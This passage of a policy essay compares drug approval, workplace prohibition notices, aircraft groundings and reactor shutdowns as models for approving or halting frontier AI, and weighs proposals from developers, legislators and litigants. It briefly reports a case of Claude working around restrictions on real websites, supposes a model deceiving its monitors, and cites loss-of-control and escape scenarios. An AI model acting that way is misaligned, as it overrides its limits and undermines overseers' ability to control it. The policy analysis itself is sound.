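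Opponents think any gate would do too much harm. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points to beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because people blame them for approving a harmful drug but not for deaths that occur while they delay a good one. In ALARP terms, these incentives would produce a disproportion factor above 1 that no legislature had chosen.

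The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. This comparison overstates the problem, since most of those years go into research and trials. *Certified Safe* puts the FDA's final review at six to ten months. Even so, a review of that length would use up at least 40% of a model's useful life, and possibly all of it. A workable approval process for AI would need to take only weeks, or happen mostly during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

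*Out of Control* also raises a constitutional objection that AI models produce speech, so requiring approval in advance could amount to unlawful censorship. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues instead that the US government could lawfully require approval for training a model, releasing its weights or offering access to it through a company's servers.

The US government briefly considered a system of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, as saying in May that future models might be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The White House soon backed away from the idea, and its June order set up a voluntary evaluation. Some lawmakers wanted intelligence agencies to see new models early, but Tech Policy Press objects that giving a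 model to the National Security Agency first does not mean it has passed a safety review.

Within weeks the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes drug-style approval but thinks this improvised version may be worse. Outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A formal system would at least require the government to publish its reasons and let companies appeal, as the FDA and its European counterpart do.

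### Approving a use instead of a model

Testing AI the way medicines are tested requires a claim to check. Eisai claimed that lecanemab slows early Alzheimer's disease, and a trial could measure by how much. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns, in its chapter *Lessons from the FDA Model*, that makers of general-purpose AI rarely make specific, easily testable claims. It adds that an AI system may work well under controlled conditions but fail in ordinary use.

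Regulators could avoid this problem by approving individual uses of a model. A developer might apply to offer a new model for reading chest scans, and a trial could assign some hospitals to that model and others to the one they already have. The second group would be the no-action alternative. The regulator would learn what the new model adds, which surveys of AI's total value can't measure.

Such a trial would reveal little about catastrophic misuse. If none of 1,795 users caused a disaster, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 600 (three divided by the number of users). To show that fewer than one user in a million would cause a disaster, the trial would need about three million users, who would have to be as likely to have bad intentions as the general public. Drug trials can usually ignore this problem because a drug mainly endangers the patients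 taking it.

Some of a model's risks, such as theft of its weights, are not tied to any single use. Suppose theft accounts for £1 billion of expected harm, and the model has ten uses worth £3 billion each. If the regulator sets the whole theft risk against the first use, the ratio of benefits to harm is 3, and the use fails if D is 10. All ten uses together have a ratio of 30 and pass. A regulator would have to weigh the shared risks once, when deciding whether the model may exist, and then judge each use by the harm it adds.

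Approving one use doesn't by itself prevent other uses. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and a hospital employee could ask a scan-reading model about pathogens. The developer would have to filter out other requests, so the approval would again depend largely on how well its filters work.

Approval by user group follows the lecanemab decision more closely. The model in the earlier examples has £30 billion of benefits and £4 billion of expected harm, a ratio of 7.5. If the developer could exclude a group of users who receive 15% of the benefits and cause 40% of the harm, benefits would fall to £25.5 billion and harm to £2.4 billion. This is roughly the effect that excluding the two-copy patients had for brain swelling. The ratio would rise to 10.6, which just passes when D is 10.

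A blood test can identify patients with two copies of ApoE4, who have no reason to cheat, but no test can identify people who plan an attack, and they have a strong reason to lie when they apply for access. A regulator would therefore have to admit only users it can vouch for, such as hospitals and established security firms, which would exclude many harmless people along with the few dangerous ones. Restricted access to cybersecurity models already works this way. The approach suits a model whose benefits come mostly from a few thousand known organizations, but it would remove most of the value of a model meant for hundreds of millions of ordinary people.

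## Halting technologies already in use

A safety authority may approve a product and later discover that the approval was a mistake, so most authorities can also stop something people already use. Their tests for doing so are usually much simpler than comparing benefits and harms, and often exclude cost.

### Prohibition notices

Under section 22 of the 1974 Act, a British inspector can serve a prohibition notice to stop an activity if they believe it involves, or will involve, "a risk of serious personal injury". HSE's *Types of notice*, a guide for inspectors, explains that the company need not have broken any law and that the risk no longer has to be imminent. The notice can take effect at once. It must state what creates the risk, and the company may resume the activity once it has fixed the cause. Ignoring a notice is a crime. HSE issued about 1,200 prohibition notices in 2024/25.

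Section 22 doesn't mention cost or reasonable practicability. A notice goes on a public register, which can lose a company business. The Court of Appeal held in the 2015 *Rotary Yorkshire* case that this loss was irrelevant, according to Pump Court's *The first word in Enforcement Notices* (2016), a barristers' blog post. HSE's guide lets inspectors postpone a notice only if stopping at once would be more dangerous than waiting, for example when workers would have to interrupt a process halfway through. By the same reasoning, an authority halting an AI model that hospitals relied on could give them time to switch to another.

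The company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. The notice stays in force in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends it (HSE, *Notice of appeal*). The Supreme Court considered what evidence such an appeal may use in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (Lady Black, 2018). In April 2013 inspectors on a North Sea installation decided that corrosion had made the stairs to the helicopter deck unsafe. One of them tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. Chevron later had the metal tested, and everything passed except the panel the inspector had hit. The court held that the tribunal could rely on these results and cancel the notice, even though the inspector had been fully justified in serving it. Lady Black added that inspectors might feel freer to act if they knew a tribunal could correct a mistake.

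Reasonable practicability may still matter on appeal. Pump Court says that HSE must first show that there was a risk, and the company must then prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. If that is right, a tribunal hearing an AI developer's appeal might have to decide whether withholding the model was reasonably practicable. But Lady Black's judgment focuses on whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice.

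An inspector can issue a prohibition notice before an accident happens, or even before the work begins, because section 22 also covers activities that are "likely to be carried on". The danger can also be indirect. Gordons' *The HSE issues first ever Prohibition Notice against an occupational health service* (2026) describes a notice against a company whose unqualified staff might have missed early signs of serious disease in workers. If the Act covered frontier developers, which is doubtful, an inspector could in principle stop a release on the day the developer announced it.

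### Aircraft groundings

Aviation authorities have usually acted after people died. The table covers the best-known groundings and the most recent one.

| Aircraft | Trigger | Who acted first | Length | Condition for return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, January 1954 | Crash off Elba, 35 dead | The airline BOAC | 10 weeks | About 60 modifications | BOAC lost the use of its only jets |
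| Comet, April 1954 | Crash near Naples, 21 dead | BOAC, then the British government | Over four years, until a new version entered service | A redesigned cabin | The manufacturer lost its lead in jet airliners |
| DC-10, 1979 | Crash in Chicago, 273 dead | The FAA, after a court order | 37 days | Pylon inspections and new maintenance rules | 138 US aircraft idle |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes, 346 dead | Ethiopian Airlines, then China | 20 months in the US | New software and pilot training | About $20 billion in direct costs to Boeing |
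| MD-11, 2025 | Crash in Louisville, 15 dead | UPS and FedEx | 6 months | Replacement of a part in the engine mounting | About $175 million for FedEx |

The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows the danger of restarting too soon. After one crashed near Elba, engineers did not know the cause, so they modified the fleet to guard against every cause they thought likely, including fire. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and a second Comet broke up 16 days later. Tests in a water tank then showed that repeated pressurization had cracked the cabin, which the modifications had not strengthened.

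The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) underestimated a warning about the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA calculated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the aircraft. It let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on the software. A second aircraft crashed less than five months later. China grounded the type the next day because the two accidents looked alike, but the FAA said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the plane a day after that statement, when satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths.

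The FAA acted faster in November 2025, when an engine and its pylon, the structure that holds it to the wing, came off a UPS freighter during take-off. Hubenko (2025), in *UPS, FedEx ground planes after Louisville crash*, reports that UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s that Friday on Boeing's recommendation. The FAA prohibited further flights the next day, and within a week it had extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar pylons. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) states that the order affected 167 US aircraft, that the cause was still under investigation and that the agency had "no definitive data" on what compliance would cost. The agency issued the order anyway because it had found an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design.

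Before the crash, both Boeing and the FAA had misunderstood the danger. Funk (2026) reports in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that Boeing had years earlier recommended closer inspections of a bearing in the pylon. UPS didn't require them, and blames Boeing for wrongly saying that a failed bearing would not endanger the flight.

The FAA allowed the MD-11 to return to service after approving a repair. According to Kulisch, in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*, airlines first had to replace a structural component, and FedEx plans to keep flying the type until 2032. *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026) puts the grounding's cost to FedEx at $175 million, or about $6 million for each of its 29 MD-11s. UPS retired its fleet instead. Less than three weeks before the FAA lifted the ban, Congressman Morgan McGarvey (2026) had urged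 the agency to make it permanent, citing at least ten MD-11s lost since 1990. His argument concerned the aircraft's whole record, while the repair addressed one defect. The FAA's brief statement about the return, quoted in Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*, does not compare the aircraft's benefits with its risks.

### Reactor shutdowns

Nuclear regulators have been more willing to act before anyone is hurt. In March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered five reactors to shut down because their designers had used a faulty method to calculate how earthquakes would strain the pipes. The reactors were Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee and two at Surry. There had been no earthquake and no pipe had broken. The owners had to repeat the calculations by an accepted method and strengthen the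 plants where necessary.

In March 1987 the NRC again acted before an accident, shutting the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner had to change its management and retrain its staff, because the equipment was not the main problem. The reactors stayed shut for about two years.

After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese power companies shut their reactors one by one for routine inspections, not under a single order. They then could not restart them without new safety checks and, in practice, local consent. A new regulator set the technical requirements in July 2013. Apart from two reactors that ran for about a year, Japan had almost no nuclear power from May 2012 until August 2015. Fourteen reactors had restarted by the end of 2024.

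Days after the Fukushima accident, the German government had the country's seven oldest reactors shut for three months. Parliament then closed them permanently, along with an eighth that was already out of service, and set dates for closing the rest. The last three shut in April 2023. In 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the original order to shut the Biblis plant had been unlawful, partly because the state had not shown a sufficient danger there. The accident had made Germans less tolerant of nuclear risk without revealing a specific new defect at Biblis.

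### What the nuclear halts cost in lives

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied the effects of Japan's switch from nuclear power to imported fossil fuels after the Fukushima accident. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions and much less in others. The economists used these differences to estimate how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and how many more people died in very cold weather because they heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. The same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths. They concluded that halting nuclear power had killed more people than the accident.

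That comparison doesn't show that the halt was a mistake. The halt was meant to prevent another accident, so the relevant figure is the expected toll of the accidents it prevented, not the toll of the one that had already happened. The effect of prices is also hard to separate from that of other changes in 2011. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that government campaigns to save electricity explained most of the fall in consumption. The campaigns raised deaths mainly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. Both papers still find that people died because they used less electricity.

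In Germany, the main danger from the nuclear phase-out was air pollution. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. They then estimated where the extra pollution went, and put the toll at about 1,100 deaths a year and the total cost at $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 put this cost at €3 billion to €8 billion.

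Suppose a major nuclear accident would cost €500 billion. At a cost of €3 billion a year, closing the reactors was worthwhile only if it reduced their combined yearly chance of such an accident by at least 1 in 170. At €8 billion, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 60. With a disproportion factor of 10, these thresholds fall to about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 600, so a strongly cautious government could come closer to justifying the closures.

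The German estimate assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as much without the closures, although the phase-out may have increased support for them. Most of the estimated cost comes from putting a money value on deaths from pollution, which depends on uncertain estimates of how deadly small increases in pollution are. Even so, the estimated cost would have to be several times too high for the closures to be worthwhile at the accident risks that regulators normally accept.

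An inspector can reasonably ignore the losses from closing a corroded staircase for a few weeks, since they are small and a tribunal can lift the closure. A halt that lasts for years is harder to defend without counting what people lose. For an AI model, that loss would depend largely on whether its users could switch to another model of similar quality.

### Orders against AI systems

The first well-known halt of a chatbot came on 30 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The regulator cited a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details, the lack of a legal basis for using personal data in training, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The regulator listed the changes it required in April, and the service returned on the 28th.

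David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect of Italy's block on ChatGPT in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the GitHub output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing the block also rose. The recovery might mean that programmers could manage without ChatGPT, or that they had regained access to it.

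Later orders have followed a similar course. In July 2024 Brazil's data protography authority stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' personal data. It lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to tell people more clearly how to object. In February 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the privacy regulator's advice, and restored them in April after changing its policies. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after promises of better safeguards.

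These orders dealt with privacy and abusive images, and the regulators could say fairly clearly what the companies had to fix. The US export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came without a public statement of what created the risk, which a prohibition notice has to include.

Developers have also halted their own activities after near misses. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This restricted only one way of testing, since Anthropic could still test models in closed environments.

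### When the first failure may be the last

Authorities generally halt a technology when they can identify a specific problem, and let it restart once the problem is fixed. The main exception is Germany, whose halt became permanent. Authorities do not always wait until someone has been hurt. The NRC shut five reactors over a calculation and Peach Bottom over sleeping staff, and section 22 lets inspectors act on predicted harm. The famous aircraft groundings did follow crashes, but they are a biased sample because the crashes made them famous.

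If accidents are frequent and small, halting a technology after the first one prevents almost as much harm as halting it beforehand. Suppose a technology would kill 1,000 people if nobody stopped it. Halting it after the first accident would prevent 900 deaths if the deaths were spread evenly over ten accidents, but none if they all happened in a single disaster. An engineered epidemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would be a single disaster of this kind.

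An authority could instead act on near misses, such as a model getting round its restrictions during a test. This can work only for disasters that give a warning. If seven in ten disasters gave one, even an authority that recognized every warning and acted in time would prevent at most 70% of disasters. A real authority would probably do worse. The FAA had evidence of a problem with both the 737 MAX and the MD-11 bearing, and in both cases it misjudged how serious the problem was.

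Deciding when to restart would be harder still. A developer that sees a model deceive its monitors may retrain it, and the behaviour may stop without anyone knowing why it began. The engineers who modified the Comet were in much the same position in March 1954, and learned only from the second crash that they had missed the cause. A developer might not get a second chance. If a failure could be irreversible, restarting should therefore require an explanation of what went wrong as well as evidence that the behaviour has stopped.

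A halt also works only while someone controls every copy of the technology. The FAA could keep all 167 aircraft on the ground, but no regulator could stop the use of every copy of a model that people had downloaded or stolen.

The 1979 shutdown of five reactors is probably the most useful precedent. The NRC could act without predicting an earthquake because the owners could no longer show that the pipes would survive one. Similarly, a regulator could suspend a model that had harmed nobody if someone found a serious error in its safety case. But the NRC could tell the owners to redo their calculations by a method that engineers already trusted, and no such method yet exists for calculating whether a frontier model is safe.

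## Whether governments or developers should decide

Nobody can yet calculate whether a frontier model is safe, so the decision to train or release one rests on judgement, which for now is mostly the developer's. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Company frameworks, the EU Code and American state laws also leave the first assessment, and often the final one, to the developer. In 2026 legislators, campaigners and some developers proposed changing this.

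### The case for government

The people an engineered epidemic would kill never agreed to the risk, and many would never have used the model. A customer can refuse a product and a worker can, at least in principle, leave a dangerous job, but strangers can refuse this risk only through a government they elect.

The developer also profits from going ahead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees "many huge problems" with letting a government block models, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

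Liability law reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. The earlier model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster costing £400 billion, so its expected harm was £4 billion. A developer worth £100 billion would expect to lose at most £1 billion in damages. It would therefore gain from releasing any model with this risk that earned it more than £1 billion, even one that did little for anybody else.

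A government can also bind every developer under its authority. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a game theory problem in which each player does better by going ahead no matter what the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back.

Letting each developer decide for itself makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, even if none of them is greedy. Suppose five developers could each build the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. A single regulator with the same error rate would allow its release 10% of the time. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers who rely on similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gap is probably smaller.

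Many people inside the companies want the state involved. On 28 July 2026 they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The AI education company SmarterX later counted more than 1,300. The statement, as quoted by SmarterX, asks the US government to support international work on the technical methods and forms of governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

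The letter asks for less than some readers assumed. It doesn't call for a slowdown now or say who would decide when to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case slowing down ever becomes necessary. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz), said only that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it down. Still, the letter is good evidence that many of the people closest to the technology don't think their employers can coordinate a slowdown alone.

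No single government can bind everyone, though. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

### The case for developers

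Developers know far more about their models than any official does. They design the training, run the first tests and see the failures that never reach the public. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing and which safeguards it adds. An official who decides only whether a model may exist would overlook most of these factors.

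Developers can also act faster than governments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own training in 2026 without waiting for a law. But governments are slow mainly when they need new legislation. The US government used existing export controls to force Fable 5 offline three days after its launch.

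That episode is also the best argument for keeping officials out, since outsiders never learned what the company had to fix. A government can abuse the power to halt models, for instance by threatening a company that has displeased it. It may also want the technology too much to block it, as British ministers' record on reactors suggests. An overly cautious regulator also does harm. Suppose the model in the five-developer example is harmless, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that all five hold it back is 1 in 100,000, but a single regulator with the same error rate would block it one time in ten, and no developer could then release it.

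Amodei adds that competition can spread good practice. He asks new Anthropic recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says these companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this "race to the top" works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safety.

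Outsiders also have reason to doubt what developers say about restraint. Scientific American reported that Anthropic called for a pause days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy. The timing doesn't prove anything about the company's motives, but it shows why outsiders would trust an independent finding more than a developer's statement, even when the developer is right.

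Hardly any of the leading developers now argue that they should decide alone. In his September essay, Amodei warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and by November he was proposing that the government be able to overrule his company.

### Amodei's plan

The November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. Lifland quotes most of the detail. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or government-licensed outside organizations would test the models. The government could then block any training, internal use or release that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". It would have to follow a defined administrative procedure,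 meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

This divides the work between government and developer much as British radiation law divides it between ministers and reactor operators. The developer has to produce the evidence, but the government apparently has to conclude that the risk is unacceptable before it can stop the developer. Uncertainty about the risk would therefore tend to favour the developer, unless the law treated a poor risk assessment as a reason to refuse. The phrase "unacceptable risk" also leaves open whether officials may consider a model's benefits.

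Lifland expects judgement calls to be disputed whatever procedure the law sets, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. An inspector could check compliance with such a cap without judging whether a particular model was safe.

The plan's speed limit doesn't require such a judgement either. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Nobody has to prove anything or weigh the benefits of a particular model. As described, the rule restricts only that one use, so it alone wouldn't stop the company from selling the model in the meantime. In ALARP terms, it is a delay that would deprive the public of fairly little.

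Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last figure is somewhat too low. Even so, they suggest that a modest restriction on how a company uses its models can gain more time than a well-publicized delay in training one.

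*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's calls for regulation had already drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to serve itself. The accusation has some merit, because Anthropic has already let in embedded evaluators and begun a waiting period, so making these measures compulsory would burden it less than rivals that have done neither.

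Other features of Anthropic's proposals count against the charge of regulatory capture. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so small competitors would be exempt. A waiting period would also probably hurt the company with the strongest unreleased model most, since that company would gain most from using its model to develop the next one. The danger of capture is a good reason for Congress not to let Anthropic draft the details, but it doesn't show that developers should keep the power to decide.

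### A bill that puts the burden on the government

In its June framework, Anthropic asked for a law giving governments authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments" (Anthropic, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). According to Quartz (2026), the dangers Anthropic had in mind were biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI-accelerated AI development. Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026.

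The blocking power would be narrow. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could do so.

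Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. His complaint overstates the problem a little, because a judge would reach this step only after the government had proved a catastrophic risk, and would be unlikely to forget it. But the draft does expressly require the court to consider the harm of blocking a model, while it treats the model's danger mainly as something the government must prove first.

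In *Edwards*, the mine owner bore the burden of proof and the test favoured safety. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to prove the danger, and would not tilt the balance towards safety.

The word "imminent" could matter even more. A model that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack killing 100,000 people is extremely dangerous by HSE's standards, but on most days nobody could say an attack was about to happen. British inspectors no longer need to show that a danger is imminent before they serve a prohibition notice.

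*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed guarding against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used it. He compared the procedure to the way courts deal with urgent dangers at work. The comparison fits American law, under which the Secretary of Labor asks a federal court to restrain an imminent danger and can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. In Britain, by contrast, the inspector stops the work and the employer appeals afterwards.

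Mowshowitz thinks frontier models need what amounts to the British order of events: "take it down first and we argue about it later". He argues that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo.

Some invented figures illustrate the stakes of the order. Suppose a model brings £500 million of benefits a month, the earlier £30 billion spread over five years, and the government receives a warning that attackers have found a way round its safeguards. If the warning is right, each month online carries a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster costing £400 billion, or £4 billion of expected harm. Suspending the model for a month while the dispute continues is then worthwhile if the warning has at least a 1 in 8 chance of being right. With D at 10, a 1 in 80 chance is enough. A court that required proof on the balance of probabilities would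 leave the model online until the chance passed 1 in 2.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) says that several days of criticism put the company on the defensive. Cimino then promised to revise the parts of the bill that override state law, but offered only further discussion on blocking. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay proposed an administrative procedure that covered training too. It also said that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could build on. The company's position had moved much closer to its critics', although an outline in an essay commits it to less than a bill does.

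### Evaluators and a duty of care

Independent evaluators could supply the knowledge that governments lack. Stanciuc explains that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the developer could choose and pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

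The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set standards for evaluators and license them. According to LawAI, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated for months over its earlier draft, and Mythos's cybersecurity abilities persuaded Trahan to support it. They introduced the bill in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, says the bill could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Hashim prefers it overall to Anthropic's draft, but thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

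Evaluators who work inside a company see more than auditors who visit. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR would have access much like an employee's, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them. Such access considerably weakens the argument that developers should decide because they know more about their models, since outsiders could then tell officials what only the staff used to know. An evaluator may report that a safeguard is failing, but someone else must still decide whether to stop the model.

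Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to combine a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Semafor also reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a safety bill whose text was not yet public.

Even if the government has the power to block a model, a developer's duty of care might cover whether to release it as well as how to build it. After a disaster, a victim's lawyer could argue that a careful company would not have released the model at all. The House of Lords accepted in *Latimer* that care can require an employer to close a factory, and an American court might reason similarly. Developers would then have to consider whether a careful company would release the model, even if the government had never tried to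 block it.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting to keep liability for negligence, so under Amodei's plan a company that obeyed the new law could still be sued.

### Asking a judge to stop five companies

Four nonprofits have asked a court to forbid five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026 (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

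The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private parties seek an injunction against unlawful or unfair business practices. ABC News reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They point to cyberattacks by AI systems and to the companies' own warnings that AI might one day destroy humanity. They object in the complaint that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". To show that they have suffered a loss themselves, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm. The companies did not immediately reply to requests for comment, and the court appeared not to have ruled by early December.

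A court has some advantages in deciding this question. It hears both sides, gives its reasons in public and has no role in promoting the AI industry, and it can act when Congress has not. The plaintiffs could also demand internal documents that no regulator has seen. California courts sometimes test for unfairness by weighing the usefulness of a practice against the harm to its victims, so a judge might have to apply something close to a justification test.

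But the judge would have to do it for everything the five companies might build. The lawsuit is about whether they may carry on their main business, and stopping that would go well beyond anything the British courts have treated as a precaution. The plaintiffs would normally bear the burden of proof, and the judge would depend on the evidence the parties chose to bring. In *Latimer* nobody had given the Lords any evidence of what closing the factory would cost. California judges may also refuse an injunction that would draw them into complex economic policy, as this one plainly might.

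An order would bind only the five defendants. Other American developers and every Chinese one could continue. The companies could therefore argue that stopping them would put less careful rivals ahead, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge. A narrower order would avoid some of these problems. The judge might, for example, forbid one company from testing models on the live internet until it had fixed a particular weakness, which is much closer to what courts and inspectors usually do.

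The table compares the four proposals that state most clearly what they want.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Burden of proof | Is training covered? | Are benefits weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Doesn't say | None set | Yes, for automated AI development | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court | On the government | The blocking power covers release and use | Yes, as harm that a blocking order would do |
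| Amodei's plan: blocking power | The government | Developer supplies the assessment; government must find the risk unacceptable | Yes | Doesn't say |
| Amodei's plan: waiting period | Nobody; the wait is automatic | None | Only the use of new models to improve later ones | No |
| Nonprofits' suit | A state court | On the plaintiffs | Yes | Possibly, under the test for unfairness |

None of them requires the developer to prove that its model does more good than harm, as a justification test would, or to show that holding the model back would be grossly disproportionate.

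### What evidence could settle it

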